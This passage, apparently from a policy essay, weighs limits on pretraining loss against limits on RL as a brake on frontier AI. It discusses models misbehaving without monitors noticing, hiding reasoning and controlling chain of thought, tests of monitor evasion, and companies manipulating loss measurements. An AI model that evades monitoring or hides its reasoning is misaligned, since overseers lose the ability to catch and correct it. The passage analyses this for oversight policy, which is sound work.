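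Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by only 0.12 points in the audits, and that gap could easily come from recognising tests. The other three models are still in the order Kaplan expects, but three scores would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

### Misbehaviour that monitors miss

Limiting prediction could be safer even if stronger base models behave better, because their misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Kaplan accepts that lower loss allows more hidden reasoning, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its chain of thought when told to. But he thinks limiting pretraining while RL continues unchecked is the greater risk, because monitors improve too. Pachocki would keep loss at its current level until something can replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

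The disagreement is about how often a model misbehaves without being caught, which is its rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that monitors miss. In an invented example, a model with a weak base and heavy RL misbehaves in 3% of tasks, and monitors miss 10% of those cases. An equally capable model with a stronger base misbehaves in 2% of tasks.

| Model | Misbehaves | Monitors miss | Misbehaves unnoticed |
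|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base, heavy RL | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Strong base, monitors slightly worse | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Strong base, monitors much worse | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

Kaplan's audit scores are evidence only about how often models misbehave. OpenAI's research on monitorability is evidence about what monitors miss, but it doesn't clearly show whether to limit prediction or RL, because OpenAI linked both lower perplexity and RL to changes that could make monitoring harder.

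Kaplan has shown that limiting pretraining alone would be a poor policy, because companies could get around the limit with RL that carries its own risks. But he hasn't shown that a given gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes from RL than from better prediction.

### Setting a limit and checking it

Pachocki does not give a value or a starting date for the first limit. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, points out that Pachocki also does not define the safety milestone or say who would verify compliance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay, but that does not make the proposal company policy.

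Any particular limit is hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. Suppose the companies chose a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, where its best model had reached 0.732. Under the scaling law from the earlier examples, reaching that limit would take about 1.5 times as much computation if the floor is 0.2, and more than six times as much if it is 0.6. The same limit could therefore stop OpenAI almost at once or let it train with much more computation first.

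A loss value on OpenAI's scale also can't be applied to Claude, because each company measures loss on its own data. Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, because the change in loss between successive models within a family matters most. But a limit shared by all companies would need a common scale. An independent body could provide one by measuring every company's base models in bits per byte on the same new, secret text, much as Huang and colleagues did with open models.

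Such a body could confirm that a loss was accurate, but not that the company had tried to make it low. If the company had changed its training schedule so that the loss stayed high until after the measurement, its evaluators would measure the loss correctly and still underestimate the model's capability. To detect this, they would need access to the company's training records, or permission to train the model a little further themselves.

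Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to employees' and could test unreleased models. Kaplan's counter-proposal relies on them. He would keep the loss as an early warning and track three other things alongside it:

- general ability after all training, using an index such as the ECI;
- the ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for that purpose;
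- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

Companies would also wait some number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on capabilities, to leave time for evaluation. This partly makes up for measuring ability only after training, because the model would not yet be helping to build its successor. Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan's list addresses this, although an index of general ability can saturate as its benchmarks do, the problem Pachocki wanted to avoid.

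Companies could also spend a pause in pretraining looking for better training methods, as Lorica notes in discussing Kaplan's reply. Once the limit was relaxed, they could apply all those methods at once, and capability would jump. Christiano described the same danger for agents, and a limit on loss would not prevent it.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total computation that companies spend on improving capabilities. If the limit covered pretraining, RL and the experiments behind both, a company would gain nothing by moving work from one to another, and the search for better methods would slow down too. It would be difficult to decide what counts as capability work, because companies would have a reason to relabel theirs. Westover and Sheffield exempt some narrow safety research and product development,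 but would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss something that speeds up progress. A large training run for a more interpretable predictor would be hard to classify, because it is meant to improve safety but would also produce a better base model.
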